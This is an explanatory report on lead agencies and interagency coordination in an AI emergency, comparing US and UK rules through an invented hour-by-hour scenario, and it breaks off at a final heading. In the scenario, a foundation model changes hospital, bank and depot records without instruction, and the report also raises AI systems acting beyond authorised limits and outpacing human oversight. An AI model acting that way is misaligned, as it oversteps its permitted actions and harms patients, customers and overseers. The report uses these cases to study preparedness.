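# Who is in charge in an AI emergency: lead agencies and interagency coordination

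## What does it mean to be in charge of an emergency, and why does AI blur it?

When a flood, an epidemic or a large cyber attack becomes too much for local services, the national government steps in and commonly names one public body, the lead agency, to direct or coordinate its response. In the United Kingdom this is usually a ministry, called the lead government department. Governments appoint a lead because an emergency rarely stays within one ministry's field. A flood can cut power, close schools and foul drinking water, and somebody has to decide which problem to deal with first.

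Artificial intelligence (AI) strains this arrangement. An AI shock is a sudden disruption that an AI system causes or drives by failing, being misused or acting outside its authorised limits. Hospitals, banks and armed forces all use AI, so one shock could reach several of them at once. Several public bodies could then claim the lead, or none might hold it. Lead-agency ambiguity occurs when no body, or more than one, can show that it is the lead agency.

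### Three meanings of "in charge"

An official who says her agency is "in charge" may mean that it has legal authority to give orders, for example to close a road, pull a medicine off the market or make a bank stop trading. She may mean that it has the duty to coordinate, which involves gathering facts, getting other bodies to agree on a plan and following up with them until they carry it out. Or she may mean that it is answerable, so its minister will have to explain the response to the public and the legislature.

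Coordination, accountability and legal authority need not all belong to the same body, and in Britain they don't. Under *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK Government's crisis manual, the lead department writes the plan for the emergency, coordinates other departments, briefs ministers, accounts to Parliament and leads on evidence to any later public inquiry. The same department therefore coordinates the response and answers for it. But the manual leaves every department's existing responsibilities unchanged, so the lead department gains no legal power to give orders to the others. The body with the strongest powers over an industry may also be the wrong one to coordinate. If a regulator's independence would stop a department from doing the whole job of a lead, the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister, looks for another department.

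Who answers to the public can also change during a crisis. In a localised emergency such as flooding, the UK Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model* puts the lead department's director of communications in command of the public message, with sign-off from the Prime Minister's office. Once a crisis crosses several departments, the Prime Minister's office sets the political direction and the Cabinet Office runs communications across government, so the department that knows most about the problem may no longer be the one that speaks publicly about it.

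### Who gives orders, and who gets the lead

Command is the power to give orders to other organisations, as when a fire chief orders the crews of three neighbouring brigades out of a burning warehouse. Coordination means getting organisations that keep their own powers to work together, as when a health ministry persuades hospitals, ambulance services and the army to follow one evacuation plan.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches an arrangement that lies between them, unified command, in which several agencies with legal authority set joint objectives through one command post. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, there is no single commander, and each agency keeps its own authority, responsibility and accountability. Agencies typically set it up when none of them has the authority or the resources to manage the incident alone, as might happen with an oil spill on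 a river between two states. However, one agency can hold up the rest by refusing to approve an objective.

Governments also need a rule for choosing the lead agency. Under a cause-based rule, the choice depends on what caused the emergency, so the interior ministry leads after a terrorist bombing, whatever the bomb destroyed. Under a consequence-based rule, it depends on what the emergency damages, so the finance ministry leads when payments stop, whether because of a flood or a strike.

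Real plans assign leads by both cause and consequence. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023, assigns leads for 46 types of emergency. Some are defined by cause. For example, the Home Office leads on most domestic terrorist attacks. Others are defined by consequence. The Treasury leads on disrupted financial services, the health department on disrupted health care in England, and the Ministry of Defence on disruption to the armed forces. The entry for disruption to space-based services combines the two. The Ministry of Defence and the technology department lead together if an attack caused the disruption, and the technology department leads alone otherwise. An official who does not yet know why satellites have stopped working cannot tell from that entry whether the Ministry of Defence shares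 the lead.

A cause-based rule puts the people who can stop the source of the trouble in charge, but they cannot start until somebody knows what the source is. A consequence-based rule can be applied from the first casualty, but it produces as many leads as there are damaged sectors. Under either rule, the lead may have to change. In England, a hand-over (the formal transfer of the lead from one body to another during an emergency) is planned for floods. The environment department leads the response, and the housing ministry leads the recovery. Unplanned hand-overs are harder. In the British manual's example, a fuel shortage turns into public disorder, and it may then be unclear which department should lead.

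Coordination failures tend to be gaps, overlaps or stalls. In a gap, nobody is responsible. For example, a footbridge on a county boundary collapses, and each county had believed the other was inspecting it. In an overlap, several bodies take conflicting actions, as when police close a railway station to preserve evidence while the transport ministry tells the operator to reopen it and clear the crowds. In a stall, each body waits for another, as when a water company will not warn its customers until the health authority declares the water unsafe, and the health authority is waiting for the company's test results.

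Ambiguity about the lead makes all of these problems more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them. Officials who know and trust each other often manage without a formal lead. A response can also stall when the government has clearly named a lead, if that body has the duty to coordinate but another body holds the power the response depends on.

### Why AI shocks fit badly

Emergency planners usually start from a list of hazards, mostly sorted by cause, with a responsible body beside each, and AI is often not on the list. It has no entry among the 46 types on the public British list, although the UK Government withholds a small number of risks for national security reasons. A British official handling an AI emergency would have too many leads to choose from, because the entries for critical sectors expressly cover cyber attacks and major software failures, with separate leads for hospitals,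 banks and the armed forces.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing entry to the way the government assesses risk. The UK's national assessment ranks threats by likelihood and impact, and it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years off or fall below a likelihood of one in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a chronic driver, a slow pressure that makes other risks worse, rather than as something that could itself cause an acute emergency. The paper found no body responsible for working out, across departments, what the state would need to be able to do in an AI crisis.

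Australia has a similar gap. Its crisis framework assigns a leader and a plan to each hazard, but AI incidents don't fit neatly under any of the hazards, according to *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. The nearest category is the cyber incident, which covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. The piece argues for a dedicated AI plan, but a reader could accept its point about definitions and still doubt that remedy.

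*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) supports a more modest reading of China's preparedness than The Strategist, which describes China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that call for monitoring and prevention, but much of the technical work of implementation remains to be done. Listing AI incidents also doesn't by itself establish which agency leads. The governance index in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reflects this distinction, with separate criteria for whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether explicit arrangements between agencies exist, and whether a country has held emergency exercises with AI scenarios since 2024.

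A government could quickly amend its list, but an unknown cause is a harder problem. A model that starts giving wrong answers may look much the same from outside whether its developer made a mistake, an intruder altered it or it took a course of action that nobody authorised. If the cause determines who leads, a fault would fall to product regulators and the ministry for the affected industry, and an attack to the police, the cyber security agency, the intelligence services and perhaps the military. Many plans have no lead for a system that acted on its own. More than one explanation can also be true, since an intruder might alter a model in a way that makes it exceed its limits. Finding the cause may take hours or days, while hospitals go on treating patients. Waiting for proof delays the response, but officials who guess may bring in people with the wrong contacts, powers and secrecy rules.

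A handful of companies also make the leading foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models on which many products in different sectors are built. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, count 3,611 AI uses that US federal agencies had reported by April 2026, including some in health care, and name Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as leading providers to the federal government. The count does not show how many of those uses depend on the same model, which an emergency planner would most like to know. One supplier's mistake can disrupt several sectors at once, as has already happened with ordinary software. In 2024 a coding error at the cyber security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports, health services and major news networks, according to the technology news site The Sociable.

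When hospitals and banks depend on the same AI supplier, the most useful remedy may be a single action, such as restoring the previous version of the model, that only the staff of a private company can take. A health ministry has powers over hospitals and a bank supervisor has powers over banks, but neither may have any over the supplier. Mengesha and colleagues found hints of this problem in a pilot exercise when they judged whether a competent government could improvise various crisis measures in time. They thought it mostly could not, and measures involving privately owned AI infrastructure looked even harder to improvise. This evidence is weak because they rated only 13 of their 65 measures, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves.

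### An invented emergency, hour by hour

The following case is invented. No country has faced anything like it, and the AI incidents that governments dealt with in 2026 were narrower. Invented crises are a normal tool in this field. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND ran one AI crisis scenario four times with a simulated Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council.

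A company supplies a foundation model to software firms, which have built it into a prescribing assistant for hospitals, a payment-screening tool for banks and a planning system for military supplies. Overnight the company releases an update that is either faulty or has been tampered with. The timeline starts when the first hospital raises the alarm.

| Hour | What people know | Kinds of body with a claim to lead |
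|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pharmacists catch wrong doses, some after patients have taken them. Banks' software is blocking ordinary payments. Military depots are receiving the wrong orders. Nobody has connected the three. | For hospitals, the health ministry and the regulator of medicines and medical devices. For payments, the finance ministry, central bank and bank supervisor. For the depots, the defence ministry. |
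| 6 | Engineers trace all three problems to the same model and the same update. The supplier cannot say whether the cause is a fault, an attack or the model's own action. | All of the above, plus the national cyber security agency, the technology ministry or a government AI institute, and the police. |
| 24 | Investigators find traces of an intruder at the supplier but cannot tie them to the update. Logs also show the model changing records without instruction. | The intelligence agencies, the military in its role of defending the country, and the crisis staff of the head of government now have claims as well. |
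| 72 | Hospitals are working on paper. Late wages have left households short of money. Other countries report the same errors. The cause is still unknown. | The health and finance ministries for recovery, regional and local authorities for people in need, the foreign ministry for dealings abroad, and whoever is investigating the cause. The central crisis staff may still hold the whole. |

At hour 0 every sector has a lead agency and the plans work as intended, but no official above them has the job of noticing that a dosing error and a blocked payment are the same event. Incident reports alone would not solve this problem. The Future Society, an advocacy group, points out that California, New York and the European Union have adopted requirements to report AI incidents, while no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

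By hour 6, someone must make a decision that affects everybody. The health ministry wants the previous version of the model restored immediately. The bank supervisor fears that a sudden change in the middle of the business day will cause a second outage. The cyber security agency wants a copy of the running system before anyone touches it, and the defence ministry will not discuss in front of the others what its depots use the model for. Each position is reasonable. If two of these bodies instruct the supplier directly, their instructions overlap, and if they all wait for the cyber security agency's copy, the response stalls and the delay harms patients.

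The claims to lead at hour 24 are stronger because they rest on a possible attack, but responding to an attack also involves secrecy. An intelligence agency may be the best placed to find an intruder, but if it takes the lead, it may have trouble telling several hundred hospitals what to watch for. Three days in, the legislature wants someone to testify. The health minister is accountable for the patients, but she may have had no say in how long the faulty model kept running.

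The case is simplified in that one update reaches every customer at once. In reality, some customers would probably still be running an older version, and a military system might run on an isolated copy. The errors would then appear unevenly, and officials would take longer to see that they had a common source.

The number of bodies that might claim to be in charge is growing. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the term an executive order told US federal bodies to use for AI). It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it together with the heads of the consumer-protection and federal personnel agencies and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group will review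 how agencies learn of AI breaches and system failures, which is the weak point at hour 0 (Townhall, 2026, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*). Under the president's announcement, its task is to coordinate, and it has no power to give orders to an agency or a supplier and is not made the lead in a live emergency.

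## Who would lead in the United States?

In a live AI emergency, American officials would rely on older rules for cyber attacks, disasters and critical infrastructure, because the Super Intelligence Force would not take charge. Those rules name several leads, each for a different job. In the autumn of 2026 the White House began rearranging the offices above those leads.

### A lead for each job in a cyber incident

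Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016. His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often after attacks: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) covers cyber incidents, which it defines as events on or through a computer network that endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computer systems or the information in them. The definition does not require an attacker. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Several related incidents can meet that threshold together.

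The response to a significant incident then splits into three jobs that run at the same time:

- The FBI leads threat response. It investigates, collects evidence, works out who was responsible and looks for ways to stop them. The directive gives this job to law enforcement because such incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign government.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which it now does through its civilian cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps victims protect their systems, looks for others with the same weakness and assesses whether the damage could spread.
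- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads intelligence support. It combines what the agencies know about the threat and identifies what they still need to find out.

In a message reprinted in Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, officials explained the split in roles by comparing a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and the FBI looking for the arsonist. An AI shock may have no attacker for the FBI to find.

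A federal agency whose own systems fail must also manage the effects on its staff and the public. Private companies manage these effects themselves, while the department responsible for their industry gathers information on the damage. The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) sets different rules for military and intelligence networks. It makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence responsible for both on the intelligence agencies' systems.

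Officials grade incidents on a six-level scale, described in Matthews's Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (November 2026). Level zero (white) covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents. Wider consequences are unlikely at level one (green) and possible at level two (yellow). At level three (orange), officials expect a measurable impact on areas such as public safety or the economy, which is close to the definition of a significant incident. Level four (red) is a severe incident, and level five (black) is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

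The scale measures harm and does not determine who leads. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office have the same jobs at the black level as at orange. The scale could also mislead officials about a fault in a shared AI model. A few wrong doses at one hospital might be rated green until someone connects them to blocked payments at a bank that uses the same model.

The agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body of the lead agencies, the departments responsible for the affected industries and, where useful, companies and state governments. The senior committees of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing body of senior officials that the White House chairs. Any two agencies that usually take part in the Cyber Response Group can also ask for one. A group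 must form when a significant incident hits infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security judges could cause catastrophic regional or national effects if it failed.

This threshold is low, so two departments that disagree about the cause can still convene the coordination group. But the group has no commander. Each agency keeps its legal powers, and it keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. Disputes go to the Cyber Response Group and then, if necessary, to the National Security Council's committees. The owner of a broken federal computer system also keeps control of it. If the incident affects several agencies, the FBI, CISA and the White House budget office must send the owner a joint written recommendation on restarting the system, but the owner decides.

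### Disasters and critical infrastructure

The National Response Framework is the federal government's guide to responding to disasters of every kind. It groups federal help into functions such as transport, communications and public health, and assigns each a coordinating agency. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, organises much of that help on the ground.

Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* restates that the Secretary of Homeland Security is the "principal Federal official" for managing domestic incidents. Under the memorandum, the department may coordinate federal resources after terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies, or when the president asks it to. It gains no power to give orders to the Treasury or the Pentagon, so despite the title, the secretary would not be the single lead that an AI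 shock would need.

When a cyber incident also has physical effects, Obama's annex requires the cyber group to combine with the lead agency or group managing those effects, but it doesn't specify who runs the combined group. If a faulty AI tool harmed patients, cyber and health officials would have to decide who leads themselves or ask the White House.

Biden's memorandum, known as NSM-22, replaced a directive more than a decade old, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. It adds leads by industry. Each sector of critical infrastructure has a sector risk management agency, the department that deals with its companies day to day. The list attached to the 2016 directive assigned financial services to the Treasury, health care to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the defence industry to the Pentagon. AI had no sector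 of its own, so the supplier of a foundation model would most naturally have fallen under information technology, which was assigned to the Department of Homeland Security.

Under NSM-22, a sector agency can lead the federal response to certain incidents "primarily impacting" its sector. That works for a failure confined to hospitals, but a failure that hits hospitals, banks and military depots together has no primary sector.

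NSM-22 makes the director of CISA the National Coordinator, who has to find and manage risks that involve several sectors, including cases where they all depend on the same technology. This is the closest the American rules come to assigning responsibility for the foundation-model problem, but the role mostly concerns analysis and planning before an emergency. If the agencies disagree about their shared duties, they take the matter to a council that works by consensus, and then to the National Security Council. This process could be slow early in an emergency.

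### Which rules are still in force

The 2016 directive, PPD-41, appears to remain in force. Biden restated its three leads in 2024, and it was not one of the two older orders on national security systems, the most sensitive government networks, that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded in June 2026. NSM-22 also seems to be in use. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) quotes a CISA official who described the agency in November as the national coordinator, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that sector risk management agencies still have a part in CISA's latest strategy.

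The detailed plan for carrying out these rules is out of date. The government published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 on Obama's orders. In its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), CISA promised a revised edition by the end of 2024. In December 2024, it instead released a draft for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024). Comments closed in February 2025, and Matthews still described the update as a draft in November 2026. The draft keeps the same three leads, so the delay has not put them in doubt, but officials are still working from a plan that predates today's foundation models.

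The United States also lacks two arrangements that would help officials spot a shared failure. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA issues a final rule. MeriTalk reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review on 11 November. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can only encourage most private hospitals and banks to report, though federal civilian agencies already have to. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework that let companies and agencies coordinate confidentially on infrastructure. A replacement was under consideration in early 2026.

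### The offices that now sit above these rules

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The chief of staff was Susie Wiles in October and is now Stephen Miller. If the Force's 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due at the start of February 2027.

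CISA is not in the group, though it already deals with critical infrastructure operators every day. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out its absence the day after the announcement, noting that the Force's task is to coordinate the government's dealings with those operators and AI companies, among others. The members Fortune names also include no one from the FBI, the Treasury or the health department, though the list may be incomplete.

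In 2016 the intelligence director's office had a support role, supplying intelligence while the FBI investigated and the Department of Homeland Security helped the victims. Those assignments still apply, because no order has formally moved responsibility for responding to incidents. But ten years later the intelligence director chairs the government's AI body, and the agency that helps the victims has no seat on it, so an AI company with a serious problem might now reasonably call Clayton first.

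CISA still claims a coordinating role in AI security. Three weeks after the president announced the Force, CISA published a strategy that includes leading "national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including superintelligence", according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026). CISA and the Force now both claim to coordinate overlapping parts of AI security, which makes operators more likely to get conflicting requests.

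The same strategy gives lower priority to all-hazards work, which is preparation for emergencies whatever their cause, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA will concentrate on driving intruders out of the infrastructure whose loss would do the most harm. That focus suits an emergency caused by a hacked model better than one caused by a model that fails by itself. But Geller (2026) reports in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* that an internal memo of 2 November lists understanding risky dependencies between infrastructure systems among CISA's main aims. An AI model shared by several industries would be an obvious dependency to examine.

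In late November Clayton took on a third job, filling in as National Cyber Director, the official who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Sean Cairncross had left the post after a run of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a person familiar with the change said the president thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. The president chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, and Clayton is filling in until the Senate confirms her.

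On 25 November the White House announced that its cyber policy and operations teams would move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, MeriTalk reported. This partly restores the 2016 design, in which the Cyber Response Group answered to the National Security Council. The move could also affect who settles disputes during an incident, because Obama's annex made his cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" chair of the Cyber Response Group, and the reorganisation may change who that successor is.

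The government's specialists in testing AI models are in a weaker position. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director, so the head of its parent institute is acting in the role. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The Commerce Department has a seat on the Cyber Response Group, through which the specialists could contribute, but the 2016 directive predates the centre and assigns it no role.

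CISA, which would do most of the practical work with victims, has no confirmed director. Nick Andersen has been its acting director since February 2026. The president's nominee, Palantir's security chief Mike LoSapio, faces opposition from both parties. CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a congressional hearing on 19 November. The White House says the agency has added more than 200 people in critical roles, expects to hire more than 400 others and is now exempt from the usual hiring limits. It has not said how this will change the agency's total staff, and the hearing's figures may already include some or all of the 200.

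### The case for and against the new arrangement

The administration argues that the work of the intelligence director, the Force and the cyber director overlaps, and that Clayton is serving as cyber director only until the Senate acts. Sabin (2026) reported in *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* that a White House spokeswoman described a "whole-of-government approach". The White House says that moving the cyber teams under the two councils will integrate the government's cyber programmes. It also stresses that Davies knows the field, and a former CISA official told Sabin that Davies could speak well on it.

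This argument has some merit. In the invented emergency, no official could connect the failures in separate sectors. Someone who sees the intelligence, talks to the AI companies and coordinates cyber policy is well placed to do that. Interagency disputes were also already supposed to end up at the councils.

The critics mainly complain about the people and resources underneath. A former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with no cyber leadership team. Another official thought the government would leave companies to explain events to the public. The former CISA official said the changes could concentrate more authority in the White House. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said LoSapio lacked the independence that running CISA requires. Critics also fear that officials could soften the AI standards centre's findings to please the industry, while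 others expect that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money and attention.

Most of this criticism comes from unnamed former officials and political opponents, so it deserves some discount, but the evidence of vacancies and staff losses does not rely on them. The administration's reforms may well improve coordination at the top, but they would do little for a hospital that needs help from CISA if the engineer who would have provided it left in 2025 and has not been replaced. Clayton's several posts could also conflict. If the FBI and his own intelligence office disagreed about releasing information, other agencies might doubt that he could help settle the dispute neutrally as acting cyber director.

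### The invented emergency under American rules

In the emergency described earlier, an update to one foundation model disrupts hospitals, banks and military supply depots overnight. For the first few hours, the sector rules work. The health department deals with the hospitals, and the Treasury deals with the banks. The Secretary of Defense handles the depots, provided their planning system runs on the Pentagon's own network. CISA is responsible for spotting dependencies that cross sectors, but it may hear about the private victims late or not at all.

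At hour 6 engineers trace the problems to one update, and officials can use PPD-41 if they agree that this is a significant cyber incident. Tampering would clearly count. A faulty update probably would too, because the model is corrupting records and the definition does not require malice. A harder case would be a model that runs normally, with valid access, but gives dangerous advice. If the incident counts, the health department and the Treasury can together request a coordination group without waiting for the FBI to find a culprit. The group's members would then divide the work roughly as follows.

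| Task | Lead under the current rules | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether an intruder altered the model | FBI | Little to lead if there was no intruder |
| Help hospitals and banks protect and restore their systems | CISA | Can advise them, but the directive gives it no power to order a fix |
| Assess what foreign governments may have done | Director of National Intelligence's office | Must protect its sources, so it may share little with hospitals |
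| Keep patients safe | Department of Health and Human Services | Has no say over banks or depots |
| Keep payments moving | Treasury | Has no say over hospitals or depots |
| Restore the depots' planning system | Secretary of Defense | Can act without waiting for the civilian agencies |
| Explain why the model changed records without instruction | Nobody | The AI standards centre has relevant skills but no assigned role |
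| Decide whether the supplier restores the old version for everyone | Nobody in government | The supplier decides, unless an emergency statute gives an official the power |

Only the last two tasks are specific to an AI shock. The coordination group could agree on a joint request to the supplier, and a company in that much trouble would probably comply. But if CISA wanted the old version restored immediately and the Treasury wanted to wait until the banks had closed, neither could overrule the other. The question would go to the Cyber Response Group and then to more senior officials, while the supplier waited or decided for itself.

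The president could settle this by naming a lead. NSM-22 allows him to direct a sector agency to lead the response to an incident that mainly affects its sector, or to have the Department of Homeland Security coordinate federal resources. By hour 24, when there are signs of both an intruder and a model acting on its own, he might prefer Clayton, whose offices cover intelligence, AI and, for now, cyber policy. No standing rule would prevent or require that choice, and the lead agencies named in 2016 would keep their separate jobs under Clayton.

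By hour 72 the hospitals are using paper records and households are short of money, so federal officials would probably have to merge the cyber group with whatever group was managing the wider harm. Congress could call the heads of the FBI, CISA, the Treasury and the health department to testify about their own parts of the response, but none of them would have had the authority to decide how long the faulty model kept running.

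## Who would lead in the United Kingdom?

If it is unclear which UK department should lead an emergency response, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response, and leads it where necessary, until the Prime Minister's office names a lead department. American rules leave such cases to negotiation or to the president. In the UK, an AI emergency would therefore have a default coordinator from the first day. Preparation is weaker, because the public list of lead departments doesn't assign any department to plan for one.

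### How a department becomes the lead

The Cabinet Office decides which department leads on each risk. On the UK Government's list, the lead is usually the department that already makes policy on the subject and knows the sector the emergency would hit, so the Treasury leads when financial services fail.

Before an emergency, a lead department has to look out for new risks in its field, estimate how likely a reasonable worst case is and how much harm it would do, try to prevent it, and test its plans. Afterwards, it leads the recovery if central government needs to be involved, and passes on the lessons.

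One body can own a risk while another leads the response to it. The Met Office, the national weather service, identifies the risk that volcanic ash will disrupt flights, but the transport department leads the response. The Met Office also identifies and assesses the risk of severe storms, but when a storm hits, the transport, health, energy and other departments each deal with the damage in their own sector. The Cabinet Office coordinates them from the outset if it expects the effects to span several sectors.

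The storm entry could be a model for AI. An expert body would watch the cause, sector departments would handle the damage, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate without first having to settle who leads. However, a faulty update to an AI model may arrive overnight, whereas forecasters can often see a storm coming days ahead. Because the supplier can withdraw an update, someone also has to decide whether it should, which is not a choice anyone faces with a storm.

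### When the Cabinet Office and COBR step in

Local services handle most emergencies without central government. The UK Government's Amber Book describes two further tiers for emergencies that need a national response. A lead department coordinates the response when an emergency affects several sectors, or one severely, and local services need national help. The Cabinet Office takes over coordination, through COBR, when the effects cascade across sectors or borders and the lead department lacks the capacity or powers to manage them. These thresholds are only a guide. Another reason to use COBR is that an event is rare and differs substantially from what planners assumed, and an AI shock would probably qualify for that reason alone.

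COBR meetings, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, are Cabinet committee meetings with no fixed membership, and what ministers agree there binds the whole government. Officials normally meet first to identify what ministers need to decide. The chair is usually the Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state, who has to set aside departmental priorities while chairing.

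British ministers could use a single meeting to settle a dispute over when a supplier should restore the old version of a model, which is an advantage over the American coordination group.

The lead department used to have a larger role in COBR. Under older UK Government guidance, it coordinated the response to the middle tier of emergencies from there, and the Home Office did so from the start of any terrorist attack. Now the Cabinet Office coordinates, while the lead department advises on policy and leads on the cause of the crisis and its main impact. In an AI emergency, the cause and the main impact could fall within different departments' expertise. If a model gave patients the wrong doses, for example, the technology department would know most about the model, but the health department would know most about the harm.

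It is also unclear who would answer to Parliament. The Amber Book makes the lead department, through its secretary of state, accountable for the collective central government response. It also makes the Lead Minister accountable for that response. The Prime Minister chooses the Lead Minister, who is often the lead department's secretary of state but can come from another department. If the Prime Minister chose a Cabinet Office minister to lead in an AI emergency, that minister and the technology secretary could both be accountable for the same decisions.

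### How the government classifies AI, and who owns it

The National Risk Register is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The list of lead departments covers every risk in the register and some others. Mengesha and colleagues found that the assessment treats AI as a chronic driver, a slow pressure of the kind the government examines separately in its Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025. Slow pressures call for policy over many years, so nobody needs to be named to lead an emergency response to them.

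A good argument for this classification is that much of the danger from AI takes the form of familiar emergencies that happen faster or more often. The Director of MI5, the domestic security service, has described AI as "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons, according to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026). The departments that lead on those emergencies still have the relevant expertise when an attacker uses AI. The classification works less well when one model fails in several sectors at once, because the model is then the source of the emergency.

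The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) comes closest to being responsible for AI as a whole. It provides AI policy leadership and strategy, according to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), so it would be a natural choice under the Cabinet Office's usual test. But the list names it for telecommunications and satellites, and its policy role does not make it the lead in an AI emergency.

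The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, knows more about how advanced models behave. It tests them and advises ministers. In late November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute's staff could help establish whether a model had acted on its own, a job no American agency has been assigned, but coordinating hospitals and banks would be a very different task.

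The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of cyber attacks and investigates the attacks. When an attack disrupts a critical sector, the list assigns the wider response to the department responsible for that sector, not to the NCSC. Britain therefore has no public equivalent of the three standing American leads for significant cyber incidents.

The Home Office leads the response to most domestic terrorism and to most chemical and biological attacks. If someone used a chatbot to help make a pathogen and then deliberately released it, the Home Office would lead. If the same pathogen escaped from a laboratory by accident, the health department would lead the response in England. The use of a chatbot would not affect which department led, but officials might need days to learn whether the release was deliberate.

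Other departments deal with AI in their own fields because the list makes them responsible for spotting new risks there. The health department would watch for faults in hospital software, and the Treasury for faults in payment systems. Neither has an obvious reason to ask whether the hospital software and the payment systems depend on the same foundation model.

Burnham has announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing ...", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement gave the committee this broad policy remit but no role in a live emergency. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a Financial Times report that Burnham had pledged to take personal charge of Britain's defence against AI risks. His involvement could speed up decisions, but it would also make the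 response depend heavily on one busy person.

A recent attack partly shows how the work is divided. On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, detected an intrusion and took some services offline. Pylas (2026) reported in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that the department itself explained the disruption to the public while working with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. LBC's *DWP cyber incident ‘probably an attack’, former UK technology chief says* reported that the data protection regulator was also in contact with the department.

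Four days later, Burnham told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and asked the department to have experts draw lessons for the rest of government. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to commission a review of every department's cyber defences. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned that his view of AI's role was not a completed forensic finding.

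The list of lead departments has no specific entry for benefits. For government services that it doesn't cover elsewhere, it only requires the Cabinet Office to support the response. In practice the affected department led the response, which was workable because the attack disrupted one department and regular payments continued. This arrangement would be much harder to use in an emergency that affected several departments.

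### The Covid-19 Inquiry's case against the model

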